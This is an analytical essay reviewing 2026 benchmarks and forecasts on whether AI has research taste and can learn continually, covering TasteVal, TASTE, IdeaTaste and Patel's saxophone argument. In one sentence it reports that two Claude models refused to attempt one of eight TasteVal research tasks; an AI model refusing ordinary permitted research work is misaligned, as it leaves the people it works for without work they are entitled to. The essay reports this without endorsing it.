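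Others have used "taste" mainly to mean choosing what to study. In IISc's *Fireside Chat*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, connects taste with asking the right question and forming one's own hypothesis, and calls it "probably the hardest thing for machines to be able to mimic". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2026 podcast that current models lack taste, according to the notes in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. In the notes, taste is defined as the ability to identify promising and impactful directions, and its absence is described as limiting how fully models can replace researchers. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* reports that Brown has also said GPT-5.6 is better at AI research than most human interns. Brown's two remarks are compatible, since interns seldom decide what a laboratory studies.

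Anthropic used the word more broadly in June 2026, when it described research taste and judgment as a human advantage "for now". Its examples covered all three meanings: picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to believe and recognizing when to give up on an approach. Anthropic said the largest remaining gap was in the work of its most senior staff, who decide what the team should build next quarter. A new employee, by contrast, might fix a button that someone else has found to be broken, and a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down.

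These are all claims that AI lacks research taste, but none includes a prediction of how long that will last. Hassabis uses "hardest" to rank taste among scientific abilities, but he doesn't give a date for when AI will acquire it. Anthropic's "for now" could mean a few months or many years. Anthropic also suggests that taste might be "just another AI capability" that arrives late, so it half expected its own claim to become false.

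The claims that taste is necessary vary in strength. Brown's claim is about fully replacing researchers. *Does AI speed up research?* makes a stronger one, that gains in experimentation and data analysis might not speed up research at all, because taste is a bottleneck. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is evidence against this for AI research, since people there still choose most of the problems. But the essay is about research in general, and other fields may be slower to benefit.

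### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's June essay also describes a test of judgment during a project. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher temporarily took the session off course. It showed various Claude models the record up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

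Anthropic picked these moments because the human's choice left room for improvement, and almost any sensible suggestion has a good chance of beating a known mistake. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, therefore reads too much into these numbers when it takes 50% to be the point at which "a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's". Anthropic itself warns that the comparison is not like for like. In a footnote, it reports that at 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

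Together, the two sets give a rough idea of how a model would compare with researchers in ordinary work. Suppose researchers make a poor choice in a share *w* of their decisions and a strong one in the rest, and that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. The model then proposes the better step with probability 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*), which is above one half only if *w* is above 68%. If Anthropic's researchers make poor choices less often than that, their judgment was still better overall than the model's.

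The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because every model faced the same selected moments, but it isn't overwhelming. With 129 moments in each sample, two equally good models would differ by 12 points or more about one time in twenty, and the actual difference was 13. Comparing the models moment by moment could be more precise, but Anthropic published only the totals. The judge was also a Claude model and might be biased toward Claude's reasoning. The 20% figure shows that it didn't favor Claude every time, but a smaller bias could remain.

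*Sci∏vot* (2026), by a team from the University of Maryland, Stanford and elsewhere, selects cases the opposite way. Over six months, senior researchers ran AI agents on 26 projects in six scientific fields and stepped in when they thought an agent had misjudged something. The team turned 248 of these corrections into a test, in which a model chooses between the agent's original plan and the human's alternative. At medium reasoning effort, four of five leading models did worse than chance, because they tended to prefer the agent's plan. The best result at any effort setting was 63.5%.

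Selecting for errors makes any group look bad, whether models or people. *Sci∏vot* also includes a fairer comparison, in which researchers new to the projects chose the human correction 73.4% of the time, about ten points above the best model. Part of this gap may come from similarities in how people think, since the answer key is a senior researcher's opinion. Still, the newcomers had not been present for the original decisions, so their score suggests that outsiders could recognize merit in the corrections.

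Neither test concerns problem selection. Someone had already chosen the question in each case, and the model only had to help answer it.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It calls this "experimental taste" and leaves out the choice of problems. A model called the Researcher receives one of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. It may propose experiments and read the reports, but it may not write the code. A second model, the Coder, writes the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing by being a better programmer.

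Each Researcher can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant literature first. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same budgets. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline, which is a higher bar than the average expert's attempt.

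The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needs to reach score *s*) / (computing time the model needs to reach *s*)

Here *s* is the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the model first reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, and the expert needed the full 40, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. A laboratory with such a model could get the same result in half the time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers from six runs per task, then the geometric mean across all the tasks.

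Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So it reached the weaker run's score with less than half the computing time the best experts needed, though the true advantage could be small. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its confidence interval includes 1, so the test doesn't show that it beats the experts. Both models refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, and removing that task for everyone barely changed their scores.

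The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they compared final scores regardless of computing time. On that measure, the models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The expert's diminishing returns could explain some of this difference. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the last 5%. A model that finishes its 40 hours at 95% gets a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. A slightly better model that reaches the expert's full score in 20 hours gets 40/20 = 2. The multiplier is eight times higher, although the final scores may differ by only 5% or so. So a multiplier that doubles every three months doesn't mean that a model's research becomes twice as good in that time.

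#### When there is no score to look at

After each experiment in these tasks, the Researcher sees a score on validation data that closely predicts the final score on hidden test data. Much research lacks such a score. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks in which models could see neither the score nor the formula behind it. They did not test Opus 5.5 on these versions, but the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for the older Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5.

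With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see their scores as they worked, so 0.54 compares a model without the metric to a person with it. Experts would presumably have done worse without it too, and the model might still have equaled them. The experiment suggests that models depend on clear feedback, but it doesn't show that they depend on it more than people do. In nearly every run, the models tried to replace the missing metric by building their own test sets. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held back some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

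#### Invention

Skeptics sometimes say that AI can tune existing methods but not invent new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions into four classes. A submission was "tuned" if it followed a known recipe, "composed" if it put known parts together in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" if it had a structural part that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and a search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ones, found no inventions either.

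The human submissions contained no inventions either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. An expert with 40 hours on a single chip does well by combining methods that already work. So the test gives no reason to think that models are less inventive than experts under these conditions, and it can't show what either would invent with a year and a large computing cluster. The results do suggest that the rising trend has come from better tuning and adaptation, so it could slow if further progress requires new ideas.

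#### Reading the results

In the records, the models were weakest at deciding whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The best human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. It seldom stopped one early except for a bug.

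Predicting results is a related skill, because a researcher who can foresee an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their test, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Progress is slow, and if the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Experts did not take this part of the test.

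### Judging proposals

Researchers also have to compare ideas before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

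At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another, colleagues shared the preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading the proposals, and some from real differences over which techniques would work.

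To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the key 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key 60% of the time. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing would produce.

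The 77% is approximate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores that might have come from different researchers. Where a single researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. The models' scores have error bars of about ten points in each direction. Even so, a 17-point gap is probably too large to be luck.

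Some of the gap may have more to do with instructions than with taste. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the scoring guide told researchers not to dwell on how well it did so. The models were given the same guide but still put too much weight on this. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the key on 69% of 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Fable 5 also did better with more thinking, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

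Agreeing with experts also doesn't guarantee being right. Kanke cites two studies of the same research ideas. In the first, experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. In the second, researchers carried the ideas out, and the models' advantage disappeared. The experts' initial ratings were therefore a poor guide to how the ideas would turn out, and a model that disagreed with them could have been correct.

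#### Ranking their own experiments

Kanke's own test, run in October 2026, does check ideas against results. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received seven language processing papers from August and September, which were too recent to have much follow-up work. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated how likely each was to pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how much they deserved to be run. Other agents tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three language models then audited the results.

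In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most. Choosing at random would give 20%, which suggests that the models have some ability to pick out their best ideas, although always picking the experiment the model wrote down first does about as well. The models' choices beat this rule by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. In nearly half of cases, the model's first choice was the experiment it had written first. Of these experiments, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone.

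The proposals were better than the rankings. The auditors and other judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. About 60% of the experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, compared with 10% of those from Claude Fable 5.1. A skeptic who says AI proposes only the obvious next step would be right about some leading models and wrong about others. Across all six models, about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction.

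Language models made all these judgments, and the auditors tended to rank obvious experiments higher, so a researcher who prefers risky ideas might score poorly. Kanke had no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a scientist's favorite among five ideas is the best. The models also had the information that all their experiments would run regardless of rank, which gave them little incentive to rank carefully.

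### Choosing what to study

Few tests address the choice of problems directly, partly because it can take years to learn whether a choice was good. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a small one. A model reads about a piece of research and picks a direction to pursue next, and the test checks whether its pick matches the original researchers' recommendation. The eight models often chose differently. Sometimes a model's pick changed with the order of the options, which suggests that it had no real preference. In other cases the pick stayed the same, so the model did have a preference, but the test can't show whether its direction was better than the researchers'.

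Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judge AI research proposals by comparing them with later research. They gave AI agents the papers published in four fields up to the end of 2025 and had the agents write more than 90,000 proposals. They then looked for similar ideas in papers that people published in 2026. A language model compared each paper's problem, motivation, approach and research plan with those of the closest proposals. Rarer matches, such as a shared research plan, counted for more than common ones.

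By this measure, human papers overlap with one another by only 10% to 14%, depending on the field, and Zhong and colleagues call this the human level. The AI proposals reached 18% of that level on average. They did a little better at choosing which earlier papers to cite, at 26%. Drawing on far more proposals helped only a little.

We can infer little about the best AI systems from this result, because Zhong and colleagues tested none of them. Their six models were Llama 4 Scout (from April 2025), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Haiku and Flash-Lite are the small, cheap models in their families, and none of the six is the flagship model of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

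Idea matching is also a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but experts who reviewed a sample of proposals and papers without being told which were which gave its proposals an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest, and its proposals averaged 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. These ratings are rough because the sample included only 16 proposals per model. But if a model that matches human ideas more often has worse ideas, a low matching score doesn't prove bad taste.

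The reviews are better evidence for the skeptics. Reviewers thought the AI proposals much less likely to succeed than the human papers (50 against 71). Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, so they probably weren't excellent ideas that people had missed. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since researchers mostly publish ideas that worked, while nobody had tried the proposals. Reviewers also labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, and some may have marked them down for it.

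Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI is weaker at deciding how to pursue a problem than at choosing one, which would mean that skeptics who point to problem selection have picked the wrong ability. But the numbers don't support this very well. The agents covered most of the topics people worked on only when the experimenters assigned the topics. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered just 36 kinds of task when it was free to choose, while an equal-sized set of human papers covered 200. It also shared a problem with only about 2% of the human papers, whereas 19% of the human papers shared a problem with other human papers. A model that returns to the same few problems when free to choose doesn't seem good at choosing them, though a stronger model might do better.

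AI companies' practice is consistent with agents lacking research taste. Kanke cites METR's risk assessment of four leading AI developers in early 2026, which found no sign that these companies let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget. This is weak evidence about what the agents could do, because a company may have other reasons to leave those decisions to people, such as safety or accountability.

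### Why the tests disagree

The best model beats experts on TasteVal but is well behind them on TASTE. Newer models don't explain the difference, because Claude Opus 5 did no better than guessing on TASTE but was about level with the experts on the four TasteVal tasks that had a messy version, scoring 1.12 on the ordinary versions. The difference must come from what counts as good judgment on each test.

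| Test | What counts as good taste | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Reaching a score with less computing time | Best expert attempt on each task |
| Baig and colleagues | Agreeing with researchers about proposals | Other researchers, about 77% |
| Kanke | Ranking one's own experiments as auditors later do | None |
| Zhong and colleagues | Having ideas like those people went on to publish | 2026 papers compared with one another |

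A researcher who saw promise in an idea that the rest of the field dismissed would lose points for it on TASTE and IdeaTaste, but would gain points on TasteVal if the idea worked. Someone with conventional opinions could predict colleagues' preferences well without ever making a discovery. A poor result on one of these tests therefore doesn't contradict a good result on another.

Feedback probably matters too, as it seemed to in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. A model taking the TasteVal test can see a score and change its approach, while a model comparing two proposals gets one attempt and sees no result.

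### A verdict for each meaning

If taste means choosing experiments for a problem that someone else has set, the claim that AI lacks it is now false for small tasks with a clear and quick score. The claim was true fairly recently, since Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of only 0.14 on four of the tasks. Anyone who said in 2025 that AI lacked this kind of taste was right at the time, but wrong if they added that AI would take five years to acquire it. The question is still open for problems without a clear score. The one direct experiment covered four tasks and left the experts' conditions unchanged, and the corrections in *Sci∏vot* suggest that people still notice when a project is going wrong more reliably than models do.

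The claim that AI interprets results poorly has held up better, although the evidence for it is thin. Jaffe and Sherburn saw leading models accept small improvements without checking whether they were due to chance, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied drew sweeping conclusions from weak data. But Opus 5.5 couldn't have beaten the experts if it had badly misread its own experiments. No test has yet isolated interpretation and compared the best models with people on it.

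The claim that AI can't choose good problems has been neither refuted nor established. Citation predictions rely on a doubtful proxy, and IdeaTaste used weak models and a questionable measure. TASTE comes closer to testing the claim, since choosing between proposals is part of choosing what to study, but it only tested whether models agreed with researchers who had trouble agreeing with each other. No published study has had leading models and experienced researchers each choose problems and pursue them, then compared the results.

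Whether AI needs taste to fully automate AI research also depends on what "taste" means. If it means the ability to choose problems at all, AI needs it by definition, because choosing problems is part of the research. That claim predicts nothing, and the important question is how good the choices have to be. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that's right, mediocre taste might be enough for a long time. A skeptic can answer that somebody still has to decide what to scale up, and that a bad decision can waste a lot of computing power.

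The answer affects how fast automated research could speed itself up. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to the feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, algorithmic progress could sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, it could do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the spending. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI development might accelerate. This raised from 51% to 88% the chance that improving taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation. Skeptics dispute its assumption that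 the choice of problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn didn't measure, improves as fast as the design of experiments.

#### Whether "choosing problems" is a new goalpost

Now that a model has beaten experts at designing experiments, a skeptic may reply that the taste that counts is the choice of problems. This criterion predates the result, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. One of Owen's researchers put finding the important problem at the start of the research cycle in 2024, Mahajan and colleagues included choosing good projects in their definition in 2025, and Anthropic listed choosing "which problems matter" first in June 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn say that picking problems is a significant part of taste that their test leaves out, so an optimist who cites the 2.3 as proof that AI has research taste claims more than they do.

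But most of the earlier statements were broader than this reply. Mahajan and colleagues spoke of judgment throughout a researcher's decisions, and Anthropic included knowing when an approach is a dead end. A skeptic who used "taste" that broadly and now uses it only for choosing problems has given up part of the claim and should say so, even though the old claim already covered choosing problems. Someone like Hassabis, who spoke of asking the right question, has much less to concede.

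The narrower version ought to yield a prediction too, according to the four questions for judging a changed claim. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can propose far more experiments than anyone has the resources to run, so progress depends on deciding which directions get computing time and which to drop. Kanke suggests testing that decision by giving an agent and human researchers each the same fixed budget to divide among their own ideas, and letting them change the division after the first results. A skeptic who believes that AI can't choose problems should be willing to predict that the researchers will fund better experiments, and to say how much better.

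## Second case: the claim that AI cannot learn continually

Researchers acquire much of their taste by seeing which of their own projects succeed. An AI system that forgets each project when it ends can't do this, so a lack of continual learning might explain a lack of taste. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes continual learning as crucial for learning from mistakes and developing research intuitions. The claim that AI cannot learn continually is also easier to track than the claim about taste, because Dwarkesh Patel has restated it several times since June 2025 and attached dates to it.

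### Patel's argument

Patel (2025) set out the argument in a June essay on AGI timelines. He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, even though they are short, self-contained and involve only text. He still hired people, because a human editor notices small things, works out what the audience likes and gets better over months. A model stays at the level where it started, because users can't give it lasting high-level feedback.

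Patel compared this to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next beginner studies the teacher's notes and has to play a Charlie Parker piece on the first try. Patel thought that even the best written notes would not produce a saxophonist.

He granted that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, then improved once it had his rewrites to work from. But it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an optimization after its harness condensed the session, because the summary left out the reason for it.

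Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that companies could still automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each kind of job. Patel gave 50/50 odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. An AI video editor, for instance, would have to understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. He gave little reason for choosing 2032. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, but he noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, a comparison that supports a forecast of five or ten years about as well as one of seven.

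In December Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument to automated AI researchers. AI companies were paying for simulated workplaces in which models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets, and he argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. He also described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and it is impractical to build a training pipeline for every such task.

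The macrophage example is persuasive for jobs full of small local tasks that few other people do, but AI research at a large company isn't such a job. If thousands of agents work on the same codebase, the company can afford to train a model on it. The argument from spending is also weak. A company that sells to office workers has reason to teach its models spreadsheets now, even if it expects them to learn on the job in three years. Patel accepted that it makes sense to build skill with common tools into models once.

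### How a model can retain what it learns

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers, and developers normally freeze them at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the main ways around this, which differ in where they store new information.

The simplest way for a model to learn continually is to keep everything in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Each new word depends on all the text in the window, so a correction near the start can affect everything the model writes afterwards. The model's weights stay the same, and the effect disappears when the text leaves the window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. Epoch AI reports that windows have been growing about 30-fold a year, but thinks they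 are still too short to support much continual learning, especially if the record of past work consists of screenshots.

The harness can also save notes in a file or database. When a new task starts, it searches for relevant passages and copies them into the context window, a technique called retrieval. This takes up less of the context window than keeping everything, but it fails if the agent didn't write down the right thing, the search misses it, or the model misapplies it. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a saved note when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. The post also argues that notes give a model information without making it more intelligent, and that gains in intelligence come only with the next model.

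Developers can also change the weights. They calculate how to adjust each weight so that a better answer becomes more likely, and then the model needs no reminder in its context. The danger is that the same weights store everything else the model knows, so the adjustment may erase old abilities. Researchers demonstrated this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. One partial remedy is to mix old training examples with the new ones. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large matrix of weights *W* alone and trains a small addition to it:

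*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer reports that this method works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

Researchers have tried more ambitious designs. Google's Titans attaches a small memory module that updates its weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, also from Google, has layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can absorb new information while slow ones preserve the old. But its test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model has. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just made the model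 "forget a little bit less". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more hopeful and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in being right, since he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

### What counts as continual learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by a group called the CLE Team, covers all these methods with one formula:

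(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for what the harness retains outside them, *e* for new experience and *U* for the learning procedure. Under this definition, an agent can learn by changing θ, *s* or both, provided it aims to do later work better without losing what it could already do. An agent with frozen weights can change only *s*.

Patel's opponents can therefore agree with him about every fact and still say that AI learns continually:

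| What continual learning requires | Does AI lack it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Changing the weights during use | Yes, in the standard commercial models that researchers have tested |
| Any lasting improvement in later work, including through notes | No, but the improvement is modest and unreliable |
| Learning on the job as well as a person does | Probably, though no benchmark has compared the two directly |

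Patel's bet uses the last of these definitions, which specifies how well the AI must learn but doesn't require it to store what it learns in its weights. An AI video editor that understood his preferences after six months because it kept excellent notes would meet his standard without any change to its weights. His saxophone argument implies that this can't happen, so the argument could turn out to be wrong whether or not the date in his bet is right.

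In the analogy, everyone who reads the notes is a beginner. A frontier model starts a job with a great deal of skill, so it is more like an experienced saxophonist reading about a new band's habits. Notes can work well for that, but they work less well for skills that people can't put into words. In June, Patel expected summaries to be fragile outside software engineering, which he called "very text-based". Much of AI research is software engineering, so that exception matters more for automating research than for automating most other jobs.

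### The forecasts so far

In December 2025 Patel predicted that labs would "probably release something next year which they call continual learning", and that it would count as real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take 5 to 10 years after that, until roughly 2031 to 2036. This range includes his earlier date of 2032, so he changed his estimate little, if at all.

The forecast for 2026 is hard to score because a company could make it true by renaming an existing memory feature. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a start-up, Engram, whose founders want to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights and regard memory and continual learning as "two sides of the same coin". This partly fits the forecast, but Patel seems to have had the large laboratories in mind, since he expected their rivals to copy the feature quickly. OpenAI's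 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork have memory and skill features that *Continual Learning Exam* treats as a foundation for continual learning, but that description comes from the benchmark, not the companies. This evidence neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, which runs to the end of December.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published on August 7, 2026, Patel still held that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to rely on notes between sessions. He also made the saxophone argument bolder. He imagined an infinite line of students, each adding to the notes, and claimed that no text they could write would let the next one play well on the first try. The claim covers every possible set of notes, so a single success would refute it. He described continual learning as still to come and gave no new date for it.

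Patel's expectations about competition did change. In December he expected that the first company to make continual learning work would not see runaway gains, because others would soon replicate it. In August he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate, since the most popular model would learn from the most work, and that customers would find it hard to replace a model that knew their organization. The two views may be compatible, because a rival can copy a method without acquiring the experience. Patel didn't explain the change, but it concerns who will profit from continual learning, not whether AI has it. He has kept the same test for what AI must do since June 2025. His eight predictions can't be tested yet, because they describe what will happen once continual learning works.

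### Which part the critics deny

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people from more useful work. Transformer reports that he thinks developers can make AI learning indistinguishable from human learning if they keep enlarging their systems. He accepts that AI doesn't yet learn as people do, but denies that solving this takes a special algorithm. If he is right, Patel's estimate of how long the limitation will last is probably too long. Automating research could still require continual learning, because AI would gain that ability on the way.

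Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agreed that nobody had solved continual learning yet, but argued that models could have a transformational impact without it, at roughly their existing level. For instance, Patel could show a model many examples of his edits at the start of each session, and programmers could explain the reason for an optimization in a comment beside the code, where the agent would see it before changing anything. Mowshowitz suspected that AI would first solve the problem in some way that doesn't resemble human learning. He was inclined to bet against Patel's dates for both AI handling taxes (2028) and AI learning on the job (2032), though he wanted a more precise definition of the latter.

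Mowshowitz also claimed that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. His example shows that a task can require practice from people without requiring it from a machine. It doesn't answer Patel's complaint that the model can't learn from its own attempts, since Mowshowitz would be the one learning.

Two commenters on Patel's June essay put the events in a different order. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance of humanlike continual learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first, then to automate AI research, and then to find better ways of learning within the same year. Until then, developers could approximate continual learning by training the model on new data every week and eventually every day. Patel finds this order "super implausible".

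Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also expected fully automated AI research to come before AI learned as efficiently as the best people. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,000 lifetimes' worth, to train one model. A model that learned as much from each calculation as a person does would end up vastly more capable than anyone. Greenblatt therefore considers human-level learning a very high standard, and argues that AI companies can make up for poor learning by using far more data and sharing what one copy learns with all the others.

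The arithmetic shows that such efficiency would be more than enough to automate research, but not that it is unnecessary. Greenblatt's argument that research could be automated without it depends on whether the workarounds are good enough. He named two weaknesses of current models that the workarounds would have to make up for: the models don't reliably judge whether their own work went well, and they don't learn enough from each attempt.

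#### Douglas and Amodei

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, predicting that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The forecast has a deadline but no standard for "satisfying". If notes and longer context windows count, he can say he was right. If he meant that AI would learn on the job as well as a person, the results published through November make success this year look very unlikely. A company could still have an unreleased system that does better.

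Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", which is a claim about how long the limitation will last. In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that current agents don't learn continuously, because Anthropic deploys them with fixed weights. He then said he was skeptical that continual learning was necessarily needed, but added "we don't know yet".

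Amodei could consistently hold that a problem is easy and that nobody has to solve it. But a listener who heard only the newer remark might think he was disputing Patel's description of today's models, when he had just agreed with it. He also had a safety reason to change emphasis. A model that keeps changing after release could develop faults that no earlier test would have caught, and he suggested that the world might one day choose to do without continual learning for safety. That would be a reason not to build it even if it made AI more capable. He did not say what continual learning might be unnecessary for. He mentioned that some people consider it a barrier to making AI more humanlike, which is a different goal from automating research.

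### Testing whether experience helps

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned anything from them, because it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, addressed this in June by running each system twice. In one run it retained its experience from earlier problems, and in the other it started every problem afresh. The difference between the scores is the gain from experience. They then divided this by the room for improvement:

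normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40% without experience and 55% with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a product database with confusing labels and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, and the agent has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

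The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had a normalized gain of 25.4%. Its gains were large in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals but minimal in poker, disease studies and work on an unfamiliar codebase, which is the most relevant of these tasks to AI research. The same model had a gain of only 18.2% when it relied on a notepad, which supports Patel's complaint that summaries lose information. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than with its full history, and GPT-5.4 gained about 20% with either its full history or a retrieval system called Mem0. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simple context beats dedicated memory systems, which is fair for most of the systems they tried but too strong for Mem0, judging by gain alone.

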